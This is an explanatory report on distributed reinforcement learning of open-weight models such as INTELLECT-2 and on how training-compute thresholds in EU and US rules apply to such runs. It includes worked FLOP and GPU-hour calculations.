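# Distributed reinforcement learning on open-weight models and training-compute thresholds

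## Released models, reinforcement learning and compute thresholds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen family, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi family. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train such a model further. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers can take up most of the computing, and separate machines can share that work even if their owners don't know one another. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind on a model with 32 billion parameters. The company Prime Intellect opened the run to contributors around the world.

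Some AI laws use training-compute thresholds, which place extra duties on developers whose models take more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. These duties include testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. Thresholds suit a company that trains a large model from scratch on its own chips. They suit further reinforcement learning on a downloaded model less well, because someone else already did the compute-intensive training and the new run may be tiny by comparison.

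### What a release hands over

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. The parameters get most of their content from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. All later training is called post-training, and it normally includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL).

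The line between pretraining and post-training is partly a matter of convention. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) places a further stage, mid-training, between them for specialist knowledge and long documents, and notes that data and objectives can overlap between stages. A rule that treats pretraining and post-training differently therefore depends on a boundary that developers draw themselves. Continued pretraining, in which someone trains a released model further on next-token prediction with new data, differs from RL and can use far more data.

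Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which SemiAnalysis dates to February 2026, was released as a set of weights and configuration files, according to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up roughly 800 gigabytes, and Qwen's instructions run the model on eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The model uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters to process any one token, so running and training it takes much less computation than its full size suggests. Anyone who downloads it gets the result of Qwen's training without having paid for that training, and Qwen has no technical means of recalling the copy or seeing what happens to it.

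The releaser is the developer that publishes the weights, a modifier is a party that trains them further, and the starting model is the model the modifier begins with. The starting model has often already been trained beyond pretraining. Prime Intellect's run started from Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, whose model card lists pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL as completed stages, so the run added more RL to a model that had already had some. Qwen names an earlier model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the base of QwQ-32B. Qwen also describes the published weights of Qwen3.5-397B as those of the post-trained model. A guide to RL software, NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5*, lists "Base" versions of two smaller models in the series but only the plain version of the largest, which suggests that a modifier who wants the largest model has to start from the post-trained weights. The data company Mercor started from those weights in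 *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026).

Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, almost certainly belongs in the same group. Qwen's model card lists Kimi K2.5's scores on instruction following, tool use and software repair beside those of finished assistants, and models straight out of pretraining do poorly on such tests.

Further RL starts from a model that its releaser has already trained with RL, perhaps extensively, so the resulting gain does not measure how much RL can improve a model that has had none.

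### Reinforcement learning with answers a program can check

Suppose the training problem is: what is the sum of all the positive divisors of 28? The divisors are 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28, so the answer is 56. The model attempts the problem four times. Because it picks each token partly at random, the attempts differ:

- one lists all six divisors and gives 56;
- one leaves out 28 itself and gives 28;
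- one forgets the 1 and gives 55;
- one misses 14 and gives 42.

Each complete attempt, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. A checking program compares each rollout's final number with 56 and gives 1 point to the first rollout and 0 to the other three. The average score is 0.25, so the first rollout is 0.75 above average and the others are each 0.25 below. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, also divides these differences by the spread of the scores, here about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The training software then makes the first rollout's tokens somewhat more likely and the other rollouts' tokens somewhat less likely.

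No human wrote a model solution. The program did not check the reasoning, so a rollout that reached 56 through two cancelling mistakes would have earned the same point. If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the average would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group, although generating it would have taken just as much compute.

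Success is usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In the same example, a model that is right in one attempt out of four has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. RL could raise pass@1 towards 68% merely by making the model do reliably what it already did occasionally, and much of the argument over what RL adds is about how often it does only that.

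Simple programs can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Jaghouar and colleagues used a symbolic checker for mathematics and ran test programs on code. When a simple program can't check the answer, developers often use a second language model to judge it, as Mercor did for office tasks in law, banking and consulting.

Actual runs repeat the cycle thousands of times. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single GPU for 1,500 steps. Each step used eight questions with four answers per question, for a total of 48,000 short answers. *Glasseek* (2026) trained a search agent from a 9-billion-parameter model. Its RL stage used only 12,800 rollouts but occupied 32 GPUs for about two days. The number of rollouts alone is a poor measure of a run's size, since one rollout may be a paragraph and another a long chain of searches.

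In a distributed run, contributors supply the hardware that generates rollouts. The trainer, a set of machines usually under one party's control, computes the parameter updates from scored rollouts. The coordinator is whoever sets the task, runs the trainer and holds the resulting weights.

### How large 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are

All these thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measure an amount of computation and are easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measure a chip's speed. A model's cumulative training compute is the total FLOP used in every stage of its training, including those used earlier to train its starting model.

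The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example in which Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and training uses half of it. At that rate, one H100 running continuously for a year (one GPU-year) performs about 1.56 × 10²² FLOP.

| Training compute | H100s running for one year | What the number does |
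|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 6.4 | European Commission's rough test for a "general-purpose" model |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 640 | EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 6,400 | reporting line in US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked |

A university department can reach the lowest figure, while the highest requires a large data centre. The Commission chose the lowest figure after estimating the compute used to train eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

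The RL stage of *Glasseek* took 1,536 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s running at the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/37 of the smallest number in the table and 1/3,700 of the European systemic-risk threshold. Utilisation is probably lower than 50% in RL, so the true figure may well be lower.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Compute thresholds were attractive in large part because they can be applied before a model is trained. Capability tests require a trained model, but developers can estimate compute in advance because they plan large training runs before reserving thousands of chips. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins, and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

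Compute is also easy to measure. It combines model size and the amount of training data into one number, which a developer can calculate from chip usage or the model's design. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that an outside party such as a cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing their data or model design. They also estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a rental price they call rather optimistic, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and academics.

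Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found in pretraining. As compute increases, the model's error in predicting text falls at a fairly steady rate, and lower error tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. Better performance in turn allows more serious misuse. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They defend it only as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, with capability tests then used to decide what happens next.

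Heim and Koessler's case was strongest while pretraining made up nearly all of the compute. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of it. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because the scaling laws covered only pretraining and partly because people who modify models fine-tune the same model over and over. Yet the same paper cites estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A threshold that measures operations captures little of this effect, because these improvements take few operations, so Heim and Koessler proposed allowing for them when deciding how high to set the threshold.

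Since then, developers have put much more into RL. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes this change and compares how much a model can learn per unit of computing in pretraining and in RL. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token, and each correction provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. In RL with right-or-wrong scoring, a rollout of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds about half the time. The essay estimates the overall gap at a factor of a thousand to a million.

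These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the essay notes, and giving partial credit for partly successful rollouts would raise them. RL has also clearly worked on the skills developers targeted. The best guess in the essay is that RL deepens the trained skill but adds little outside it. If that is right, an operation used for RL has a different effect from one used for pretraining, and their sum is a less meaningful guide to capability. The total can understate the effect of a small RL run that considerably improves one dangerous skill, or overstate the effect of a very large run that leaves the model no more capable in general.

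### Three questions, and two ways to fall outside a rule

Mercor reports that a small RL run raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 16% to 27% on Mercor's own benchmark of office tasks, a large gain for a model that was already post-trained. The result does not settle whether RL created an ability or drew out one that the model already had. Getting a model to show the most it can do, by prompting, tools, repeated sampling or training, is called elicitation. The distinction between creating and drawing out an ability matters to regulators because a thorough test before release might reveal a latent ability but could not reveal one that later training creates.

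Whether a reinforcement learning run on a released model counts toward a compute threshold depends on which operations the law includes and whether modifying the model changes who its provider is. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the party that bears the legal duties for a general-purpose model.

When hundreds of contributors generate rollouts for a single set of weights, someone has to decide whether their operations count toward the coordinator's compute total.

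A run can stay under a threshold either because the rule excludes its FLOP or because the total is still low when they are included. Suppose a starting model took 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, all in pretraining, and an RL run adds 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 26 H100-years. Counting both gives 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the European systemic-risk threshold. Under the pretraining-only rule that Heim and Koessler recommended, the total stays at 9.8 × 10²⁴ however long the RL continues. The outcome in this case depends on the definition of training compute, which legislators can change.

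If a run the size of *Glasseek*'s started from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting every operation would raise the total to only about 2.003 × 10²⁴, and no stricter definition would bring it near the threshold. Legislators who wanted to cover that run would have to lower the threshold, which would also take in a great many harmless models, or use a criterion other than total compute.

The compute used to train the starting model can matter more than either. If that model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a rule on cumulative compute puts every modified version over the threshold from the first training step, while a rule that counts only the modifier's compute counts 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

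## How a distributed reinforcement learning run works

INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect launched in April 2025, is a good run to follow through one full cycle because Jaghouar and colleagues published its design, software and training data.

### One cycle, from weights to new weights

In INTELLECT-2, a trusted central cluster trained the model, while anyone with suitable hardware could generate rollouts. At the start of each cycle, the cluster split the current weights, a 62-gigabyte file, into pieces and sent them to relay servers, where contributors' machines downloaded them. Delivery to all contributors took 14 minutes on average. Each machine computed a checksum of the assembled file and discarded the file if the checksum didn't match the cluster's.

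The contributors' machines then generate rollouts. The software draws the questions for each contributor using a seed that it calculates from the contributor's address, the step number and the number of files already submitted. Validators can repeat the draw, so they would catch a contributor who picked easy questions or reused old ones.

The same machines also score the answers, as Jaghouar and colleagues explained when they launched the run. Code that passes only some of its tests scores 0, because partial credit might teach the model to memorise the public test cases. The contributor uploads the answers, their scores, and a numerical fingerprint of the model's internal state, taken every 32 tokens.

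Validators, which are trusted machines with their own copy of the weights, check the uploads before the trainer uses them. A validator runs the finished answer through the model in a single pass and compares the internal states with the fingerprint. This takes as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the answer token by token, and the validators check only a random sample. A mismatch exposes a contributor who ran a smaller or compressed model. Other checks look for answers cut short to save computing. If a file fails, the system penalises the contributor and removes their machine from the pool. None of the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe repeats the scoring; the reported scores only have to fall within set bounds.

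The trainer collects accepted rollouts until it has a full batch, discarding every question on which all answers got the same reward. In INTELLECT-2, a batch held 4,096 rollouts (16 answers to each of 256 questions), which the trainer used for eight successive updates. It then sent out the new weights, and the cycle repeated.

| Step | Who carries it out | What that party holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | Trainer and relay servers | The trainer has the weights and the extra data it needs to update them; the relays keep the last five versions |
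| Generating and scoring | Contributors | A full copy of the current weights, the assigned questions and their own rollouts |
| Checking | Validators | The current weights and the submitted rollouts |
| Updating | Trainer | All accepted rollouts and the new weights |

A contributor therefore has a complete, working copy of the model at each step it takes part in. The contributor doesn't have the optimiser state (the running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter), and the design gives it no access to other contributors' rollouts.

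### How the trainer turns scores into an update

The advantage is the scaled score that GRPO gives each answer. For answer *i* with reward *rᵢ*, it is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The reward in INTELLECT-2 depended on length as well as correctness. Each prompt asked the model to think for a certain number of tokens, and the answer lost 0.0003 points for every token by which it missed that target. Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens and the model gives four answers:

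| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Right | 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | 0.0 | −0.35 | −0.67 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.3 | −0.65 | −1.25 |

The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.52, so training reinforces the correct answer that met the target nearly twice as strongly as the correct answer that missed it.

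Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group about the same weight, however small the differences between its rewards. If all four answers were right, but two had 2,000 tokens and two had 2,100, the rewards would be 1.0 and 0.97. Each reward would differ from the mean by 0.015, which would also be the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +1 and −1. A trivial difference in length would affect the model's update about as much as the difference between right and wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so these answers would get advantages of ±0.015.

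The training software also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, it calculates the ratio of the token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. INTELLECT-2 gave tokens in good answers no further credit once this ratio passed 1.2. Standard GRPO has no such limit for a token in a bad answer that becomes much likelier. If the ratio for a token in the last answer above reached 100, that token would contribute about −125 to the quantity that training is meant to raise. Jaghouar and colleagues found that such terms were a major cause of sudden jumps in training that ended with the model collapsing. They capped the ratio at 4 for bad answers, which would reduce the contribution to about −5.

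### Why generation lags behind the trainer

If each stage waited for the one before it, expensive machines would stand idle for much of the run. In the shorter of INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, delivering new weights took 14 minutes, contributors needed about another 22 to produce a full batch of checked rollouts, and the trainer then worked for about 22. Run in sequence, these stages would keep the trainer busy for only about 22 minutes out of every 58. The contributors' machines therefore keep generating rollouts with old weights while the trainer works and new weights are being delivered. By the time those rollouts arrive, the trainer is two or more steps ahead of the weights that produced them, a lag engineers call staleness.

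Long answers add to this lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while a machine is writing an answer from the lag while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Some systems update the weights partway through an answer, so several versions of the model write parts of it. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *INTELLECT-3* for a later Prime Intellect model, and discard any rollout that spans too many versions.

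Staleness is a problem because GRPO works best on answers generated by the current model. Training on an answer from an earlier version may correct a mistake the model no longer makes. INTELLECT-2's trainer did not adjust for staleness. It calculated the "old" probabilities with the weights it had at the start of each training step, although earlier weights had produced the answers.

How much this harms learning is disputed. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose just as they did with no lag. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, got a worse result with a 4-billion-parameter model after 800 steps:

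| Test | One-step lag | Two-step lag | Four-step lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 72.8% | 67.4% | 63.0% |

The first experiment tracked rewards during training, with short answers. The second tested the finished models on separate problems, which is a better measure of what they had learned. However, AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the largest drop is about three problems, and the MATH-500 scores do not fall steadily as the lag grows.

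Stale answers can also look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) reports that 55.6% of answers one version old were correct, against 58.9% of fresh ones, but the gap disappeared when it compared equally difficult problems. Harder problems need longer answers, and a long answer is more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. This suggests that a one-step lag is close to harmless, but it is little evidence about a lag of four steps.

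Developers accept some staleness because the gain in speed is large. *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL, a system that separates generation from training, sped up training by up to 2.77 times. *ReFlow* (2026) describes such designs as increasingly common. Rejecting only the stalest rollouts may be a reasonable compromise. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* reports that, in mathematics experiments, this gave better results than accepting every rollout and kept most of the time saved.

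### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B and ran two main experiments over two weeks on 285,000 problems, 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming. The primary experiment set target lengths of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, and the other set target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000.

Participation was permissionless, meaning that contributors needed no one's personal approval. They installed software that checked and registered their machines. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough to take part. Each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so four can hold the weights with some room to spare. Other contributors supplied whole servers of H100s. Jaghouar and colleagues give no total number of GPUs. Their acknowledgements name 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, and one handle matches an author's name, so few people seem to have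 taken part.

Generation used between 4 and 4.5 times as much compute as training, so the contributors supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. The ratio is this high partly because the contributors have to replace every group of answers that the trainer discards.

The scores changed very little:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
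| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

On a 30-problem test, 2.2 points is less than one problem. The prompts also differed, because only INTELLECT-2's included an instruction to think for 10,000 tokens. Even if the gains in mathematics and programming are real, they are about as large as the loss in instruction following, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics and code. INTELLECT-2 also did not learn to keep to its token targets.

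Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already undergone, and suggests that a better starting model or better training problems would produce larger ones. That is plausible, but the run did not test it. QwQ-32B was also less stable to train than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained model, and Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that repeated rounds of RL make a model progressively harder to train. If so, instability would limit how long a modifier can keep training a model, even if contributors are willing to continue.

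INTELLECT-2 is much better evidence that distributed RL is feasible than that it improves capability. Machines on ordinary internet connections did most of the computing, the trainer was seldom idle, and rewards on the training problems rose significantly. But the run does not show that distributed RL makes a strong model much stronger.

However, the feasibility result depends on the model's size. At INTELLECT-2's delivery speed, each new version of the 800-gigabyte Qwen3.5-397B would take about three hours to arrive, and its weights alone would fill the memory of 34 gaming cards.

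### AuroraRL: faster delivery to rented machines

Ruan and colleagues found that, in the models they measured, one RL step changed only about 1% to 3% of the parameters in the copy that rollout machines use. That copy stores each parameter as a 16-bit number, which can change only in steps of roughly half a percent of its value, and most RL updates are smaller than that. Their system, AuroraRL, therefore sends only the changed values and their positions. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this cut each weight delivery from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes, and the receiving machine still reconstructs the weights exactly. Between the United States and Canada, five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the trainer sent the full weights.

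Ruan and colleagues rented all the rollout machines from cloud providers, so no outsiders took part. They usually used 4 to 12 A100 GPUs in Canada for rollouts and ran the trainer on 2 to 6 H100s in the United States. In some tests they spread the rollout machines over several continents. They estimate that this arrangement produces 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster with fast internal connections. They calculated the reserved cluster's speed from measurements of their own system, substituting faster transfers, and did not run the cluster itself.

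AuroraRL copes well with machines that drop out, because it assigns each question to a machine for a limited time and reassigns it if no answer comes back. It offers little protection against faked results. It accepts any result that arrives in time with the right version number and checksum, which don't prove that the machine actually ran the model. A coordinator who wanted to accept machines from strangers would have to add something like INTELLECT-2's validators. AuroraRL also leaves the memory problem unsolved, since every rollout machine or group of machines still has to hold the whole model. The largest model in the full training tests had 14 billion parameters.

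Large companies distribute RL for a different reason. Ruan and colleagues note that Cursor used GPUs in three regions for Composer 2 because no single region had enough capacity.

### Open participation after INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next large model, INTELLECT-3, from November 2025. It has 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of which are used for each token. Senghaas and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning and RL on 512 H200 GPUs over two months, with no outside contributors. The model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and 88.0% on AIME 2025, far above INTELLECT-2's scores. This comparison doesn't show how open participation affects performance, because INTELLECT-3 started from a different model and its fine-tuning used reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

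Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* is the same model after additional RL on mathematics, programming and tasks that require tools. It is unclear whose machines generated the rollouts.

Prime Intellect also offers RL as a hosted service. MPost's *Prime Intellect Lab Goes Live As General Availability Platform For End-To-End Training* describes a platform called Lab, where customers define the task and Prime Intellect's system manages rollout generation and weight delivery. Customers don't have to recruit contributors. According to the company's announcement, users completed more than 10,000 training runs during the trial period.

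Outsiders helped Prime Intellect make SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset of four million reasoning traces released in July 2025, but they were not supplying rollouts to a model while it trained. No title on Prime Intellect's blog between INTELLECT-2's release and June 2026 announces another open RL run, though other groups may have held one.

Two open projects of 2026 did pretraining instead. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that untrusted participants pretrained over the internet. Each participant used eight B200 GPUs, data-centre chips far more powerful than the gaming cards that sufficed for INTELLECT-2. Participants in pretraining compute changes to the model, which the software has to combine across the network. To make that practical, the Covenant-72B participants exchanged these changes infrequently and compressed them by a factor of more than 146.

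*Agora* (2026), also a pretraining system, checks that each machine runs an unmodified copy of the software before letting it join, because an altered copy could corrupt the shared model. An RL coordinator can admit unvetted participants and check their work afterwards, because they send back text and scores, which validators can examine before the trainer uses them to update the model.

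## How the compute of a reinforcement learning run is calculated

A developer who knows how many tokens the model generated and trained on can calculate the run's total FLOP from those counts and the model's size. Someone who knows only which chips ran, and for how long, can estimate the total from the hardware. The two methods should roughly agree, but in one detailed account of further training on an open-weight model, they differ by a factor of about twelve for the largest stage.

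### Counting from the model and its tokens

When a language model processes a token, each active parameter (each one it uses for that token) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. With N active parameters, generating a token therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

Training on a token takes 6N operations, three times as many as running the model over it. The trainer first runs the model over the token, which takes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the layers and does two calculations of the same size in each, one for the effect of the layer's parameters on the loss and one for the effect of its inputs. These add 4N operations.

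The compute of an RL run is then approximately

C = N·T·(2 + 6f + 2r) + J

where:

- T is the number of tokens the model generates in rollouts;
- f is the share of those tokens that the trainer trains on, which falls below 1 if it discards rollouts and rises above 1 if it goes over them more than once;
- r is the number of extra passes over each finished rollout to calculate its probabilities;
- J is the FLOP used by any judge models.

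Some trainers run an extra pass to get the old probabilities that GRPO needs. Many also run a frozen copy of the starting model, called a reference model, and penalise the model being trained for differing too much from it. If validators recheck a tenth of the rollouts, as they might in a run with outside contributors, that adds 0.1 to r. A judge with M active parameters uses about 2M FLOP for each token it reads or writes.

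*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a study of RL on hard problems, uses much the same method. It counts 2N FLOPs per token in sampling and 6N per token in training, and keeps the two token counts separate.

The separate counts matter because f can change the result considerably. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters that generates 10 billion tokens, with no extra passes and no judges:

| Share trained on (f) | Rollouts (FLOP) | Training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Rollouts as share of total |
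|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 25% |
| 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 57% |
| 1/12 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.0 × 10²⁰ | 80% |

Hard problems lower f, because the trainer discards more groups in which every answer failed. *Reuse your FLOPs* gives the compute needed to collect correct answers in advance. If the model needs R attempts to solve a problem, generating them takes 2RN FLOPs per token of answer. For a problem the model solves once in 50 attempts, obtaining a correct answer takes 100N FLOPs per token, and training on it takes 6N.

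### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is usually attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. The compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text, while 2N stays the same. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with an attention width of 5,120. The token at position t then needs about 4 × 64 × 5,120 × t extra FLOP. That adds about a fifth to the 2N at position 10,000 and doubles the total at position 49,000. The formula is close enough for rollouts of a few thousand tokens but can greatly underestimate the compute for an agent that works through tens of thousands, although many layers in some newer models use forms of attention that need less compute.

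T also excludes tokens the model reads but does not generate. A model that reads a 50,000-token court filing and writes a 5,000-token memo has processed eleven times as many tokens as it generated. *Reuse your FLOPs* partly avoids this problem by including the prompt in its token counts. For agents, a count would also have to include search results and documents that arrive partway through a rollout.

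A smaller gap comes from a common way of saving memory, in which the trainer discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. This can raise training compute from 6N to about 8N operations per token. Whether the repeated operations should be counted depends on the definition of training compute, since they add nothing to what the model learns.

### Counting from the chips

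The hardware formula is

C = N·L·H·U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, or the fraction of that peak the run achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

A developer can get the first three numbers from a cloud bill and the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is harder to find, because measuring it directly means counting the run's operations from the model and its tokens, then dividing by the number the chips could have done at full speed. A developer who uses the utilisation from a different run has to guess how similar the two runs were.

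In RL, utilisation differs greatly between generation and training. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so at peak speed it can do roughly 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. The chip has to read every active parameter to generate a token. At two bytes and two FLOP per parameter, a chip generating a single answer does one FLOP per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Generating many answers together raises utilisation because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them, but each answer also needs memory for its own context, which limits how many fit. The trainer doesn't have this problem because it already has the finished answers and can process thousands of their tokens at once.

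Rollout chips also sit idle because some answers are much longer than others, and because an agent may have to wait for a search engine or document database.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL when they estimate what AI companies spend. Their appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1–10%, so they are unsure of the figure.

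Suppose the 32-billion-parameter run uses H100s at 10% utilisation for rollouts and 35% for training. With f = 1, rollouts take about 1,800 GPU-hours and training about 1,540, so rollouts account for 25% of the FLOP but 54% of the GPU-hours. With f = 0.25, rollouts account for 82% of the GPU-hours. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the whole run with f = 1 costs $5,000 to $10,000.

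Saying that rollouts took four-fifths of a run's compute, roughly what Jaghouar and colleagues reported for INTELLECT-2, is therefore ambiguous. The trainer used about one generated token in twelve if compute is measured in FLOP, but more than one in four if it is measured in GPU-hours at these utilisation rates.

### The ledger for Thomson-1.0-Large

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) gives an unusually complete compute count for Thomson-1.0-Large, a model for legal, tax and journalistic work that Thomson Reuters built from Qwen3.5-397B. The developers first changed how the model handles contested political subjects, a step they call value re-alignment. They then continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens and averaged the resulting weights with the earlier ones to recover abilities that this training had damaged.

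The developers next used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then ran two stages of RL, the first on single responses and the second on long research tasks with tools. Language models running on 32 dedicated GPUs judged much of the output.

Chen and colleagues used the hardware formula, with Nvidia B200 chips at a peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

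| Stage | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Assumed utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 36,300 | 85% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| DPO, both stages | 64 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| RL stage 1: rollouts and training | 208 | 2.7 | 13,300 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| RL stage 1: judges | 32 | 2.7 | 2,000 | 35% | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| RL stage 2: rollouts and training | 224 | 5.7 | 30,800 | 56% | 1.4 × 10²³ |
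| RL stage 2: judges | 32 | 5.7 | 4,400 | 56% | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Total | | 20.9 | 87,800 | | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The two RL stages, including their judges, total about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. They account for 44% of the operations but 57% of the GPU-hours, because Chen and colleagues assume lower utilisation for RL than for continued pretraining. Judges account for about an eighth of the RL compute. The share is about a fifth for the smaller Thomson model, which was trained with the same number of judge GPUs but fewer GPUs for rollouts and training.

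Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, or at most about $5.12 per GPU-hour. All development, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million. Counting only the final run's compute leaves out most of that work.

The same is true of other developers, though to a lesser degree when only computing is counted. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Over roughly the following year, they estimate, the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

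### How far to trust the total

The ledger's total depends on utilisation figures that Chen and colleagues took from training the smaller Thomson model. For RL, utilisation was 35 ± 16.5% in the first stage and 56 ± 19% in the second. RL used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP if both stages ran at the bottom of these ranges, and about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if both ran at the top.

The estimates for the judges are even less reliable, because Chen and colleagues applied the same utilisation percentages to the judge GPUs, which only run inference. They also used a single percentage for the rollout and training GPUs combined. For the large model, they usually used 80 GPUs to generate rollouts and 128 to train. If f was close to 1, the rollout GPUs made up 38% of the total but did only a quarter of the work, so their utilisation was about half that of the training GPUs.

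One of their tests shows how a borrowed utilisation percentage can mislead. They compared 64 GPUs that alternated between generating and training with a setup that used 64 GPUs for training and another 32 for generating. Separating the tasks made each step 13.1% faster but used 50% more GPUs, so each step took about 30% more GPU-hours for a batch of the same size. Anyone who applied the same utilisation to both setups would estimate about 30% more compute for the second, although both did the same work.

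The biggest problem is in continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues mention the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens as an independent check, but don't give the result. With 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, the formula gives about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the ledger's 2.5 × 10²³. Adding the compute for attention and for recalculating results would close only a small part of that gap. For the two methods to agree, the chips would have had to run at about 7% of peak speed, not 85%.

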